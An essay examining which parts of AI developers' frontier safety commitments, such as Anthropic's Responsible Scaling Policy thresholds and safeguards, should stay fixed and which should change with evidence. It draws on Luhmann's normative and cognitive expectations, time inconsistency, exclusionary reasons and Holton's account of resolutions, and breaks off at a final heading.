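# Which AI safety commitments should hold firm and which should change with new evidence

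## What an AI company's safety commitment consists of

A frontier safety policy is a document that explains how an AI developer will handle the severe risks of its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. A typical policy describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and the protections it will have in place before releasing a model that has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Other developers followed, and most have revised their policies, as has Anthropic, which is on its ninth version.

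One of Anthropic's own thresholds illustrates a problem with these revisions. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. By 2025 it had split this into two levels, the lower of which a model would reach when it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model reached that level, Anthropic was to tighten security and argue in writing that it had the risks from misaligned goals under control. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a different one. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic adjusted the replacement, remarking that the threshold "has proven difficult to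 operationalize".

If the company set the original limit badly, it could still honour it and pay for protections that it no longer believes the model needs. It could instead change the limit, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether it had learned something or just found the limit inconvenient. Neither approach looks right as a rule for a whole policy. It helps to separate the parts of a safety commitment, because it contains both claims about the world, which can turn out to be false, and decisions about how much danger to accept, which cannot turn out false in the same way.

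### Where these policies came from

The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR wanted each developer to specify five things: the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue (limits), the protective measures it needed, the procedures for catching early warning signs, its response if a model passed the limits before the protections were ready, and some means of accountability. The accountability measures included a check on changes to the policy itself, so that they would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

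METR hoped the scheme would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Those who expected dangerous models soon would expect the limits to take effect soon, while those who thought the danger remote would expect it to require little beyond some testing. Both could sign the same document and use the test results to settle their disagreement, provided, as METR noted, that the tests were accurate enough.

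OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, described the pattern these frameworks share in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment states that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky thought of the early versions as prototypes, and warned that many of the tests and protections then in favour could seem badly designed within a year or two, once developers had learned more.

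In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted a common set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve in the future", provided they make the changes and the reasons public. That right covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the ones on setting thresholds and not deploying. It excludes only three broadly worded outcomes, the first of which is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company could apparently raise its own threshold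 without breaking the commitments, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

All of this was voluntary, partly by design. METR wanted something companies could adopt at once and revise quickly, as practice for later regulation, and it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient by themselves. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows US state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still set their own thresholds.

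METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR found that all twelve policies had provisions for updates, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute noted fuller frameworks from five of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but criticized them for still having "weak teeth".

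### One commitment in six parts

The following example is the biological weapons commitment in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It is no longer in force, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made its more demanding promises depend on what competitors do, but it clearly shows every part of a commitment.

Few people know how to make a biological weapon, fewer still want to, and the two groups barely overlap. The worry is that a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give the knowledge to anyone who had the motive.

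The most basic part of a safety commitment is the protected level, the maximum risk that the commitment is meant to allow. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it gave no figure. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) had at least indicated the size of a catastrophe, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, but it didn't specify what likelihood of such harm would be too high. A complete statement would include both size and likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A threshold for weapons would use deaths instead of dollars.

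No one can measure a probability like that directly, so developers instead use a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter measures. Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI's equivalent concerns novices creating known threats and uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. In Karnofsky's illustrative version, an attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months has a chance of success above 10 percent. These thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one and not another. Anthropic admitted in a note, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

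The next component is the evaluation, the test or study that the developer uses to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal one, as Karnofsky describes it in the Carnegie Endowment primer, would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than novices without the model. No one can run that study, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model exam questions about biology, as they mostly did in 2024.

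The exam is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it could hardly coach a terrorist through the real thing, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. As models improve and start to pass, these easier tests stop giving reassurance, and the developer has to rely on expensive studies or on judgement. Anthropic had this kind of difficulty with the research threshold in February 2026. Test results can also be wrong, because clumsy prompting can hide an ability and memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is.

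To keep a model under its lighter protections, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not show this, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

A model over the threshold needed two sets of safeguards. The first covered misuse, and had to make it highly unlikely that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could consistently get help that greatly increased their power to cause a catastrophe. The second covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can remove its refusals. The company committed to being highly protected against theft by criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target it specifically, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what they can already do.

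Anthropic promised to respond in stages if the safeguards were not ready. First, it could use quicker interim measures, such as blocking certain answers, if they gave the same level of assurance. If that was not possible, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the gap was in security. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard. The company said it should rarely need the harsher steps.

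The last part of a commitment is the procedure for applying and amending it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was below the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before going ahead. They also proposed changes to the policy. The board approved these changes after consulting the trust, and the company had to publish the new text, with a log of the differences, before it took effect.

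### Claims about the world and decisions about risk

Nearly every part contains some of each.

| Part | What it assumes about the world | What the company insists on |
|---|---|---|
| Protected level | Very little, apart from beliefs about AI's benefits | The risk of catastrophe stays at an acceptable level |
| Capability threshold | Danger rises sharply around this ability | Stricter protection starts here |
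| Evaluation | The tests reveal what a real attacker could get from the model | Unresolved doubt counts as a crossing |
| Required safeguard | These measures stop the attackers in question | No release without protection this strong |
| Promised response | Interim measures can match the full standard | Otherwise the company withdraws the model or pauses |
| Procedure | The people in charge can judge the evidence well | Changes need board approval and prior publication |

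Evidence can overturn anything in the middle column. Anthropic justified its weapons threshold partly by saying that it saw no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defences, a forecast that could prove wrong. Karnofsky points out that strict enough controls on materials and on technologies such as DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The threshold would then be too low, and the company could raise it without exposing anyone to more danger. If researchers instead found that exam questions miss the hands-on help that novices need most, the company would need more demanding tests before it could treat the results as reassuring, again without changing how much risk anyone had agreed to bear.

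The right-hand column is different because no laboratory result could show that a company was wrong to refuse a given chance of thousands of deaths. If the company later wanted a different limit, say because the refusal had become expensive, it would be changing its mind about what risk to accept, and should have to defend the change on those terms.

Value judgements and factual beliefs are harder to separate than a table makes them look. Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it set its safeguards, so its "acceptable" level of risk relied on beliefs about how much good the models would do, and those beliefs can be wrong. Phrases like "significantly help" also combine a description of a model's ability with a judgement about it.

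A bigger difficulty is that companies tend to leave the protected level vague while they spell out thresholds and safeguards at length. If a company moves a threshold without ever having said how much risk the old one was meant to allow, outsiders can't tell whether the new one allows more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

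## Expectations that learn and expectations that hold

When an expectation is disappointed, people either revise it or hold to it. A commuter who expects dry weather and gets soaked three mornings in a row starts carrying an umbrella. If someone then steals her bicycle from outside the station, she thinks the thief did wrong and reports the theft. She may also buy a stronger lock, because she has learned that bicycles left there can be stolen, but she still believes people should leave hers alone.

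The sociologist Johan Galtung distinguished these reactions in a 1959 paper, *Expectations and Interaction Processes*. Niklas Luhmann, also a sociologist, built a theory of law on the distinction in *A Sociological Theory of Law* (German 1972, English 1985). In Luhmann's terms, the commuter has a cognitive expectation about the weather, which she changes when it proves wrong. Her expectation about the bicycle is normative, meaning that she keeps it and treats the theft as a breach.

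Luhmann trained as a lawyer and worked as a civil servant before he turned to sociology. Stichweh, in *Niklas Luhmann*, connects his choice of law with the collapse of order he lived through as a teenage soldier and prisoner of war. Luhmann's theory starts from the idea that the world always holds more possibilities than anyone can attend to, and that things may turn out differently from how they seem. Johannes Schmidt and Justus Heck explain in Bora and Kretschmann's *Soziologische Theorien des Rechts* (2024), a German introduction to sociological theories of law, that expectations make this manageable because they spare people a permanent overload, though people are occasionally disappointed.

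Some expectations hardly ever fail, such as that asphalt will not sink or that leaves will be green in spring (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, *Unlocking Luhmann*, 2021). People are harder to predict because they make choices and can be mistaken or lie. Anyone who deals with them has to guess both what they will do and what they expect of him. Luhmann argued in *Social Systems* (1984) that the structure of every social system consists of such expectations about expectations. Some of them are bound to fail, so it helps to decide beforehand how to react.

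In the 1972 book, Luhmann gives a now-dated example of someone about to meet a new secretary. If he expects her to be young and blonde, he can only expect it cognitively. If she isn't, he has to adjust his expectation, and cannot ask her to dye her hair. He also expects her to be able to do the job, and if she can't, he does not feel that his expectation was wrong. He keeps it and attributes the discrepancy to her.

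People can hold a normative expectation without being confident that it will be met. A shopkeeper who budgets for shoplifting knows that some customers will steal, but still calls the police when one does.

### How a norm survives a breach

A person who keeps an expectation after events have contradicted it looks foolish unless the people around her have an accepted way of dealing with the contradiction. According to Luhmann, they need to attribute the disappointment to someone, usually the person who acted, and explain it, and somebody has to react so that everyone can see that the expectation still stands. *A Purified Sociology of Law*, Rottleuthner's (1989) critical essay on Luhmann, gives supernatural forces, insanity and class bias as examples of the explanations societies have had available. An excuse can also affirm the expectation, as when a driver who says he was speeding to get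 his wife to hospital concedes that the limit applied to him.

On this view, punishment is partly a display. In societies without courts, a blood feud showed the injured family and everyone else that the family had not given up its claim. *Legal Expectations* (Christodoulidis, 1998) describes a wronged spouse who declines to inquire further into the other's motives because there are laws for spouses who act like that. The wronged spouse does not decide to expect less next time.

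Third parties matter as much as the injured party. Christodoulidis, following Luhmann, writes that in law people normatively expect normative expectations, meaning they think officials ought to stand by the rule too. A judge who excused a theft because theft is common would also violate an expectation. The wider public's support is mostly assumed rather than measured, and Luhmann thought that norms owe some of their stability to people overestimating how many others agree.

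Norms can also survive when many breaches go unpunished, as happens in every legal system. According to Schmidt and Heck in Bora and Kretschmann, Luhmann thought that people stay confident in the law as long as they know little about both the breaches and the missing punishments. AI developers can't count on that ignorance, because outsiders study their safety policies closely. When a company openly misses an obligation, those outsiders also see whether anyone reacts.

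Holding firm to an expectation has drawbacks. A norm limits what people may do in future and, as Baraldi and colleagues point out, labels some of them deviant or even criminal before anyone knows what their motives will be. Somebody also has to pay for the police and the courts or, in a company, for the protections and the delays. People who adapt their expectations avoid these drawbacks, but they can no longer assign blame or rely on others' behavior. If the commuter had learned from the theft as she learned from the rain, she would just stop bringing her bicycle. The thief would bear no blame, and nobody could plan on finding a bicycle where they had left it.

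### Closed to breaches, open to facts

Parliaments change law constantly, even though the account so far makes it sound incapable of learning. Luhmann regarded this as the mark of modern law, which is in force because someone decided it and which everyone knows can be changed by another decision. To explain how law can both hold firm and change, he argued in a conclusion added to the second edition of his book in 1983 that the legal system is normatively closed but cognitively open. He rebuilt his whole account of law around this idea in *Law as a Social System* (1993).

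Closure means that only law can make something lawful. Speeding stays illegal, however many drivers do it, until a legislature amends the rule through a procedure set by other legal rules. Openness means that lawyers take in facts all the time. A court needs to know how fast the car was going, and a legislature may want to know how many people die at that speed.

The two kinds of expectation fit together because legal rules take the form of what Luhmann called a conditional programme, in which certain consequences follow if certain facts obtain. The if-then commitments that Karnofsky described for AI have the same form. One advantage, which Schmidt and Heck mention, is that lawmakers can change the condition or the consequence without changing the other. Suppose a building code requires a second staircase in any house of more than four floors. If fire engineers find that three floors are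 already dangerous, lawmakers can change the number, and if sprinklers prove just as good, they can change the remedy. They have no reason to change either just because a landlord ignores the code.

Luhmann also thought legislators should do most of the learning. Judges have to follow earlier decisions and can admit to very little learning, whereas legislators specialise in it and compare existing rules with possible alternatives. Judges therefore treat a rule as fixed even though legislators can change it.

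Some norms require people to learn. Patients expect a doctor to keep up with research, and they blame one who keeps prescribing a treatment after trials show it is useless. They hold firm to the demand that doctors change their beliefs when the evidence changes. A duty to test AI models works the same way. A developer breaks it by skipping the tests, even if the model turns out to be safe, or by running the tests and ignoring the results.

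Rottleuthner thinks Luhmann oversimplified the form of legal rules. Some rules state a purpose, such as the best interest of the child, and judges who apply them have to consider consequences. The protected level in a safety policy is such a rule, since it names an outcome but no steps. People can hold on to a purpose for decades, but it is hard to tell from the purpose alone whether anyone has violated it, so they also need conditional rules that show when a breach has occurred.

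Luhmann doubted that normative expectations would keep their importance. In a 1971 essay on world society, he observed that the most global activities, such as science, technology and trade, ran mostly on cognitive expectations, which people were ready to revise, while law and politics remained national. He concluded that cognitive expectations were taking the lead. In the 1972 book he added the gloomy corollary that, without a world state, the great problems of the age do not lend themselves to legal treatment. AI development fits this description rather well, since companies in several countries adapt to one another's releases and no common authority can hold them all to a rule. But Luhmann's account of this tendency is not a reason to follow it.

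### Upholding a norm and denying a fact

Someone who refuses to change an expectation may be defending a norm or just avoiding bad news, and it can be hard to tell which from outside. *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance* (Panitz, Endres and colleagues, 2021) describes ViolEx 2.0, short for "violated expectations", a psychological model of how people respond when events contradict what they thought was likely. They may accommodate the evidence by changing the expectation or becoming less sure of it. They may also immunise the expectation by giving the evidence less weight, so that little or nothing has to change.

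One way to immunise an expectation is to discount the evidence against it, by ignoring it, doubting its source or calling it an exception. A man who swats at a fly and misses can tell himself that he would have hit a slower one. Another way is to accept the event but reinterpret the expectation so that the event no longer bears on it. Panitz and colleagues imagine someone who believes that a group's members are hostile. When one of them smiles at him, he decides that the smile is meant to hide the hostility.

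Immunising is sometimes sensible, because small surprises are often noise and adjusting to every one takes more effort than it saves. But Panitz and colleagues also list less defensible reasons for it. People resist updates that would force them to accept something unpleasant about themselves or put them at odds with their peers, and there is evidence that they discount bad news more readily than good. A very large surprise may change minds less than a moderate one, because people treat it as an exception, although the research on this is not settled.

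People can also act to avoid encountering evidence against their expectations. In the model, experimentation means seeking valid information whether or not it supports what one already believes, while assimilation means seeking outcomes that confirm it. A developer would be assimilating if it believed its AI system was safe and chose the tests the system was most likely to pass.

In the ViolEx model, an expectation is a belief about how probable a future event is, so anyone who shields it from good evidence risks being wrong about the world. The shopkeeper's norm against theft is not a prediction. She can count every theft, raise her estimate for next year and still think stealing is wrong. She needs to keep track of thefts because nobody can blame or excuse a theft while denying that it happened.

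Outsiders can look at how a company explains releasing a model without safeguards after a test showed that the model had crossed the company's threshold. If the company admits that the release was a breach, it has upheld its norm, however badly it behaved. If it says that the test was unrepresentative, or that the threshold never referred to this kind of ability, it may be right, but it is disputing the evidence or the meaning of the rule, as the man with the fly and the man with the smile did. It should then have to give reasons that don't depend on the result being unwelcome.

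The two kinds of expectation are not always easy to separate. Luhmann's explanations for a breach resemble the explanations people use to defend a failed forecast. Someone who says of a thief, "He is an honest man who had one lapse," can be defending both the rule against stealing and an over-optimistic prediction of what the man will do next. A second theft would be evidence against the prediction but would not change the rule.

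### Speed limits and dose limits

Most working rules call for both attitudes. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour beside a school combines a forecast of how badly a car at that speed would injure a child with a decision about how much of that risk the town will accept for the sake of traffic. If one driver does 70, the police fine him and the limit stands, even if he hit nobody. If hospital records show that cars at 50 kill more children than the engineers had assumed, the town should lower the limit, and doing so would be consistent with having been committed to the old one.

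Suppose, though, that most drivers do 60, and some councillors say the limit is unrealistic and should rise. The speeding by itself shows only that drivers disobey, which the council could address with cameras or speed bumps. But thousands of cars travelling at 60 also amount to an unauthorised experiment. If years of good records show no extra injuries, the council has evidence about how dangerous that speed is. A breach can therefore provide evidence for changing the limit, but councillors should base their decision on the injury records rather than on how many drivers disobey.

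Drug trials can provide such evidence without breaking the rule. A nurse treats a drug's maximum dose as fixed. If she gives double by mistake and the patient is fine, the hospital still records an error, because one good outcome is poor evidence that the dose is safe for other patients. Researchers may give higher doses to volunteers in a trial, with consent, monitoring and a rule for stopping. The regulator may then raise the maximum if the trial goes well, or cut it if harm turns up at doses that had seemed safe. Patients would have reason to worry if the nurse could change the maximum herself during a shift. She treats it as fixed while the regulator treats it as open to revision, much like the difference Luhmann describes between judges and legislators.

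### Objections

Norms change, and scholars of international politics spend much of their time studying how. Gallagher and Docherty (2022), in *What role[s] do expectations play in norm dynamics?*, complain that scholars in this field use the idea of expectations loosely, and they distinguish three roles. Norms embody expectations, they create new ones, and the differing expectations of the actors involved affect how a norm spreads. On this account, a norm is unlikely to stay fixed.

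Luhmann could accept most of this. He defined normative expectations by how people respond when they are disappointed, and never said that they last forever. A legislature that repeals a law after a debate has changed a norm without treating the violations themselves as a reason to change it. But he can't rule out a norm changing without anyone deciding to change it. If a norm relies on third parties to back it and they stop reacting to breaches, people will eventually stop assuming their support, and the norm will weaken even though its text stays the same.

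Rottleuthner raises a different objection. If the two kinds of expectation differ in what people do after a disappointment, an observer can tell them apart only after someone has been disappointed and reacted. Researchers could ask people in advance how they would react, but someone might promise to hold firm and then give way, and it would be unclear which kind of expectation that person had held. Rottleuthner adds that Luhmann conceded that his categories were vague and never tried to test them in research on law. Baraldi and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic, also accept that the two attitudes sometimes blend so much that they can't be separated. They claim a clear division only for matters important enough that society has a separate institution for each, with law for norms and science for facts.

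The distinction is therefore a weak guide to what kind of expectation someone holds, but it is more useful for writing rules, because rule-makers can say beforehand which response they intend. Luhmann wrote that when people create a legal norm, they decide that a disappointment need not change it. A company could make the same kind of decision for each clause of its policy. If it doesn't, Rottleuthner's difficulty returns in practice, because the company can say after the event that its threshold was only ever a working estimate, and nobody can prove otherwise.

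Luhmann does not help us decide which attitude is justified. He treated the two as alternative solutions to the same problem, and by Stichweh's account he considered moralising divisive and kept an ironical distance from every ideology. Helmut Ostermeyer, an early reviewer of the 1972 book, objected that Luhmann concentrated on the form of norms and neglected their meaning. The objection seems fair. A gang's rule against talking to the police functions fully as a normative expectation, with blame, punishment and an attentive public. Calling part of a safety policy normative only describes how its authors intend to treat a breach. Whether they should treat it that way depends on other considerations, such as the pressure they will be under and how much others rely on their word.

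### A first hypothesis about safety commitments

With those limits in mind, the distinction suggests a way to sort the parts of an AI developer's commitment. If a test result or discovery contradicts an assumption behind a clause, the developer should revise the assumption. If someone fails to do what a clause requires, the developer should call it a breach and keep the clause.

The protected level comes closest to a pure norm, because a competitor who accepts more risk has not shown that the danger is smaller. A capability threshold, like the speed limit, should stay fixed for the model under test but remain open to revision when researchers learn more about where the danger begins. Evaluation methods should change most freely, as methods do in any science, but the duty to run evaluations and act on the results should hold firm. Developers can replace the technique behind a required safeguard,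 as with the staircase and the sprinklers, so long as the protection is as strong.

A developer that misses the deadline for its safeguards and then discovers that its promised response was unrealistic is like the councillors who want to raise the speed limit because everyone speeds. The amendment procedure is a norm about how commitments should change with experience. It should hold while an amendment is under way, although experience may show that a different procedure would work better.

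In practice, the companies make this sorting difficult. Courts and legislatures are separate bodies, but the two executives who applied Anthropic's 2025 policy also proposed changes to it, subject to the board's approval. Where a company has left its protected level vague, outsiders have reason to treat the threshold itself as the norm until the company says how much risk the threshold was meant to allow.

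## Why keep a commitment after the evidence has changed

Luhmann explained how people hold on to a norm after someone breaks it, but not when they are right to do so. There is a simple argument that they shouldn't, at least if they have learned something relevant since committing to it.

Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model with a certain dangerous ability until it has strong safeguards. A year later it has such a model but not the safeguards, and it has new evidence about whether release would be a mistake. If the evidence suggests that it would be, the company will hold the model back anyway, so it didn't need the promise. If the evidence suggests that release would be fine, keeping the promise means making the wrong decision. Either way, the company would have done at least as well to promise nothing and decide then. A rational agent uses all its evidence, so a commitment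 looks like a plan to use less of it than a rational agent would.

Economists long took a version of this argument seriously. Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 the case for tying central banks to rules suffered because discretion seemed at least as good as any rule. A central bank could always adopt the good policy a rule would prescribe without being bound by the rule. But this argument relies on several assumptions that can fail.

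### Plans that are best until the time comes

Other people may behave differently if a decision-maker stays free to change course. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even when a government has good aims and knows exactly what its policies will do.

Their example is a flood plain. Ideally, nobody builds houses there, but once people have, the best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People can predict that the government will reason this way, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. If the government had been unable to give in, nobody would have built on the plain or needed the dams.

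At each point the government does what is best in the circumstances, and it still ends up with a bad result. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the outset is not the one the government will want to follow later. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for it to arise, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even if every household has the same tastes. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains if everyone can copy it, but if the government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

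The houses are a new fact, but not evidence that the government was wrong about floods. It knew from the start that it would want to give in once people had built them. An AI developer can likewise predict that delay will look very expensive once it has a finished model. If its staff and investors expect it to waive the safeguards then, they have little reason to get the safeguards ready on time. By the launch date, waiving them may be the least bad choice. A developer that everyone expects to hold firm is less likely to face that choice.

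It is harder to see why the government should keep its word once the houses are up. Letting them flood would hurt the residents without getting them to leave the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott show that a government benefits from being unable to give in, but not that a government able to give in should refuse. If builders expect the government to relent, an announcement will not deter them. A government with many flood plains might refuse in order to protect its reputation, but otherwise it needs something more binding than an announcement.

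A law against building on the flood plain would be enough. Such a law is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself now because one expects to have worse judgment or face more pressure later. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years and are slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. A voluntary policy that a company can rewrite in a few weeks binds it much less.

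Time inconsistency is also no reason to ignore a discovery that the river has changed course. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can tell policymakers to do the same thing in all circumstances, or to respond to different circumstances in ways set in advance. A flood rule could permit houses wherever surveyors find that the water no longer reaches. An if-then commitment allows for new evidence in the same way.

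### Reasons that rule out other reasons

The argument against commitments also assumes that a sensible person weighs every reason. But Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that some reasons are reasons not to act for certain other reasons. He called these exclusionary reasons.

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, illustrates the idea with someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. The promise gives her a reason to go and excludes some of her reasons for staying away, such as being a bit tired or having an invitation to a neighbour's brunch. These are still good reasons, but she shouldn't act on them after promising, whether or not they are outweighed. Reasons of other kinds still count, so she may miss the lunch if an elderly relative urgently needs help. Raz used the term "protected reason" for this combination of an ordinary reason to do something and an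 exclusionary reason not to act on some of the competing reasons.

The excluded reasons still exist. Heuer discusses a parent who has promised to choose a school purely on the child's interests, and then finds that the best one is expensive and far away. The parent would have been lucky if the cheap school round the corner had been the best, because the fees and long journeys are real burdens. The parent may think about these burdens but can't base the decision on them. *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023) reports that Raz saw nothing wrong with going through the excluded arguments for amusement, as long as one doesn't act on them.

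This answers part of the original argument, because a firm commitment can still allow for evidence about danger. A company can exclude lost revenue and investors' impatience as reasons for releasing a model and still consider evidence that the model is less dangerous than it feared. Heuer points out that excluded reasons matter only when they lead someone to break the promise, so a company does nothing wrong if it keeps its safeguards for a selfish reason, such as their popularity with customers.

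Raz thought that people sometimes do better by excluding genuine reasons and not acting on their own assessment. *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) sets out his case. A rule adopted in advance can reduce errors when someone has to act with impaired judgement, and it saves the effort of weighing everything afresh. Raz also appealed to how people think. A soldier who disagrees with an order usually treats it as a reason not to act on his own view, rather than as one more consideration to weigh. If he disobeys and turns out to have been right, his superior will have mixed feelings, because the soldier did the right thing but the decision wasn't his to make.

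Critics doubt that excluding reasons from consideration adds anything. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* ("otiosity" means uselessness) mentions several such critics, including Noam Gur, who accepts that there can be reasons about reasons but thinks it unreasonable to exclude valid ones completely. Perry himself objects that people can allow for their fallibility without excluding any reasons. For example, an engineer who distrusts the estimates she makes under deadline can still use them but add a larger safety margin.

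Moore raises the most fundamental objection, arguing that deciding to do something adds nothing to the reasons for doing it. If people are right to stick to an earlier decision, they have some ordinary reason for doing so. They may have judged better when they made it, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The disadvantages of deciding again may outweigh the benefits, or others may have relied on the decision. If none of these is true, Moore sees no reason to treat the decision as binding.

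*In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021) replies partly by pointing to public policies, social roles and organisations, where exclusion seems natural. For example, an examiner shouldn't raise a candidate's mark because the candidate needs a scholarship, however wisely she might weigh that need. Moore's list is still a good test for a safety commitment. A company that wants to hold firm should be able to say whether it distrusts its later judgement, wants to avoid having to decide again, or has led others to rely on the commitment.

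### Resolutions and second thoughts

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would ruin his judgement. People who give up smoking expect temptation to affect their judgement in a similar way, but nothing physically restrains them. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) asks how they resist and whether resisting is rational.

He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Take a young, healthy smoker who has resolved to quit today. One more cigarette would do her hardly any harm and would help her start the morning well. If she had resolved to quit next week instead, she would have no reason to refuse it. As Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the puzzle, smoking the cigarette looks rational given her present beliefs and desires but irrational given her resolution. The resolution alone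 seems to give her a reason to refuse, which is suspicious because people can't normally create a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

Holton's solution is to distinguish revising a resolution from reconsidering it. Someone who reconsiders a resolution suspends it and becomes open to changing it. She may well then give in to temptation, because it can corrupt her judgement as well as her behaviour, so that she sincerely concludes that smoking is best. Holton compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He also cites experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, in which children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited for an adult. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, even when they saw the larger reward.

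On this account, the smoker's resolution to quit gives her a reason not to reopen the question when she has a craving. If she did reopen it and concluded that she should smoke, her resolution would be one consideration among many and might not be enough to outweigh the others. But it isn't irrational for her to leave the question closed, as long as people who make a habit of doing so generally do better at achieving their own long-term goals.

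Leaving a question closed can be sensible even when there is no temptation to resist. Holton (2009), in his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, imagines the defender of a ship who knows only that an attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With more calculation he could find the exact position and fire one missile. But he expects further attacks, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc and turns his attention elsewhere. He wastes missiles to save time, and going back to work out the position would use up the time he saved.

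Governments can make resolutions too. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, observes that Presidents Bush and Obama both said "We don't torture", Bush to state a fact and Obama to express resolve. He argues that such moral resolutions help people resist the rationalisations that temptation produces. An official who has resolved not to torture does not consider whether a particular prisoner might be an exception.

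Holton thinks it is sometimes right to abandon a resolution. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue. It is also not weak to drop a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise, unless the desire it was meant to resist produced that conviction. This exception matters a great deal for safety policies. A developer that decides in the week of a launch that its threshold was too strict may be right, but it has reason to distrust its conclusion, because the threshold was there to resist the desire to launch. One such case proves little, but a long run of revisions that all favour release would be statistical evidence of bias.

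Against this account, *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the serious objection that the intention not to reconsider is as vulnerable to temptation as the original intention. A smoker who badly wants a cigarette will also want to think again about quitting. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) likewise argues that extra reasons not to reconsider will not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

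A company has an advantage over the smoker because it can let someone who doesn't share the temptation decide whether to reopen the question. But Holton thinks the refusal to reconsider has to come from habit, because anyone who deliberates about whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. That puts companies at a disadvantage, since they settle such matters by deliberating in meetings, with revenue forecasts in front of them.

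*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests a different defence of keeping commitments, which may be the best reply to the argument against them. Someone who wants to break a resolution disagrees with her earlier self, and that disagreement can be a reason to doubt her current view. On this view, a company should treat its old policy as the opinion of a colleague who knew less but was under no pressure. The company would then be using all its evidence, including evidence about its own reliability.

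### When firmness pays

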